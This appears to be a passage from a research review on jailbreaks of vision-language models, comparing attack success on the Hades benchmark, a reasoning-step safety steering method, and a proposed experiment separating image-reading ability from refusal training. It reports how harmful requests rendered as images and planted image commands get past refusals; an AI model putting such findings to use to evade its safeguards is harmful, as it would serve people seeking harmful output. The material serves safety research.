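Further training of an existing model can also change its safety this much. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) compares Qwen2.5-VL with R1-Onevision, which other researchers made by training Qwen2.5-VL further in step-by-step reasoning. On Hades, a benchmark that combines harmful words in pictures with disturbing images, attacks succeeded 19.1% of the time against Qwen2.5-VL and 69.1% of the time against R1-Onevision. This 50-point increase is larger than the gap between Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B on *MMJailBench*.

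The lost refusals could be recovered without retraining. Ghosal and colleagues had a separate model score each step of R1-Onevision's reasoning and insert a short safety reminder when the score was too low. Attack success on Hades fell to 5.7%. The reminder didn't change the picture or the image encoder, so R1-Onevision must already have understood enough to refuse. Reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet safer against simple encodings, but training for reasoning made R1-Onevision much less safe, so the effect of reasoning on safety depends on what the training rewards.

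### Varying perception while refusal training stays fixed

A new model generation typically brings a better image encoder, more training on documents, a different language model and new refusal training. When attack success changes, any of these could be the cause. It can also stay the same because their effects cancel out. For example, if a model went from reading 40% of pictures to reading 95%, and its compliance with those it read fell from 60% to 25%, attack success would stay at about 24%.

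Researchers have varied training while leaving perception largely unchanged. Pan and colleagues' safety training made MiniCPM-o comply less often with requests it understood. In *Render Before Reading*, training on instructions shown as images made planted commands succeed more often while the image encoder stayed fixed. No one has yet done the reverse experiment, improving perception while keeping refusal training the same.

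It could start from a language model that has finished its refusal training and then stays frozen. Researchers would attach several image encoders to it in turn, from a poor reader to a good one, and train only the encoders and connectors, on the same harmless pictures. Each version would then take four tests:

- harmless pictures of text, to measure how much it reads
- typed harmful requests, to confirm that its refusals have not changed
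- the same harmful requests as pictures, with refusals, misreadings and harmful answers counted separately
- harmless requests on sensitive subjects, to detect a model that refuses everything

If poor reading were all that protected the weaker versions, the model would comply with the requests it understood at the same rate whichever encoder it used, and attack success would rise in proportion to how much text it could read. If better reading also helped the model recognize harm, that compliance rate would fall as the encoders improved. Song and colleagues' results suggest instead that the rate is highest with encoders that recover most of the text but not all of it.

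Even in this design, a new encoder would change both how many of the words reach the language model and the form in which they reach it. Visual tokens that more closely resemble typed words might trigger more of the refusals the model learned from text. That would be a real effect of better perception, but it could differ between two encoders that read equally well, so the experiment would need several encoders at each level of reading ability.

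Researchers could test how visual detail affects safety without training a new model. Google lets users choose how many visual tokens Gemini uses for an image, so researchers could send the same images to the same model at several settings. The weights, and therefore the effects of refusal training, would stay the same. This would measure only the effect of more detail, which is one part of what a better encoder provides.
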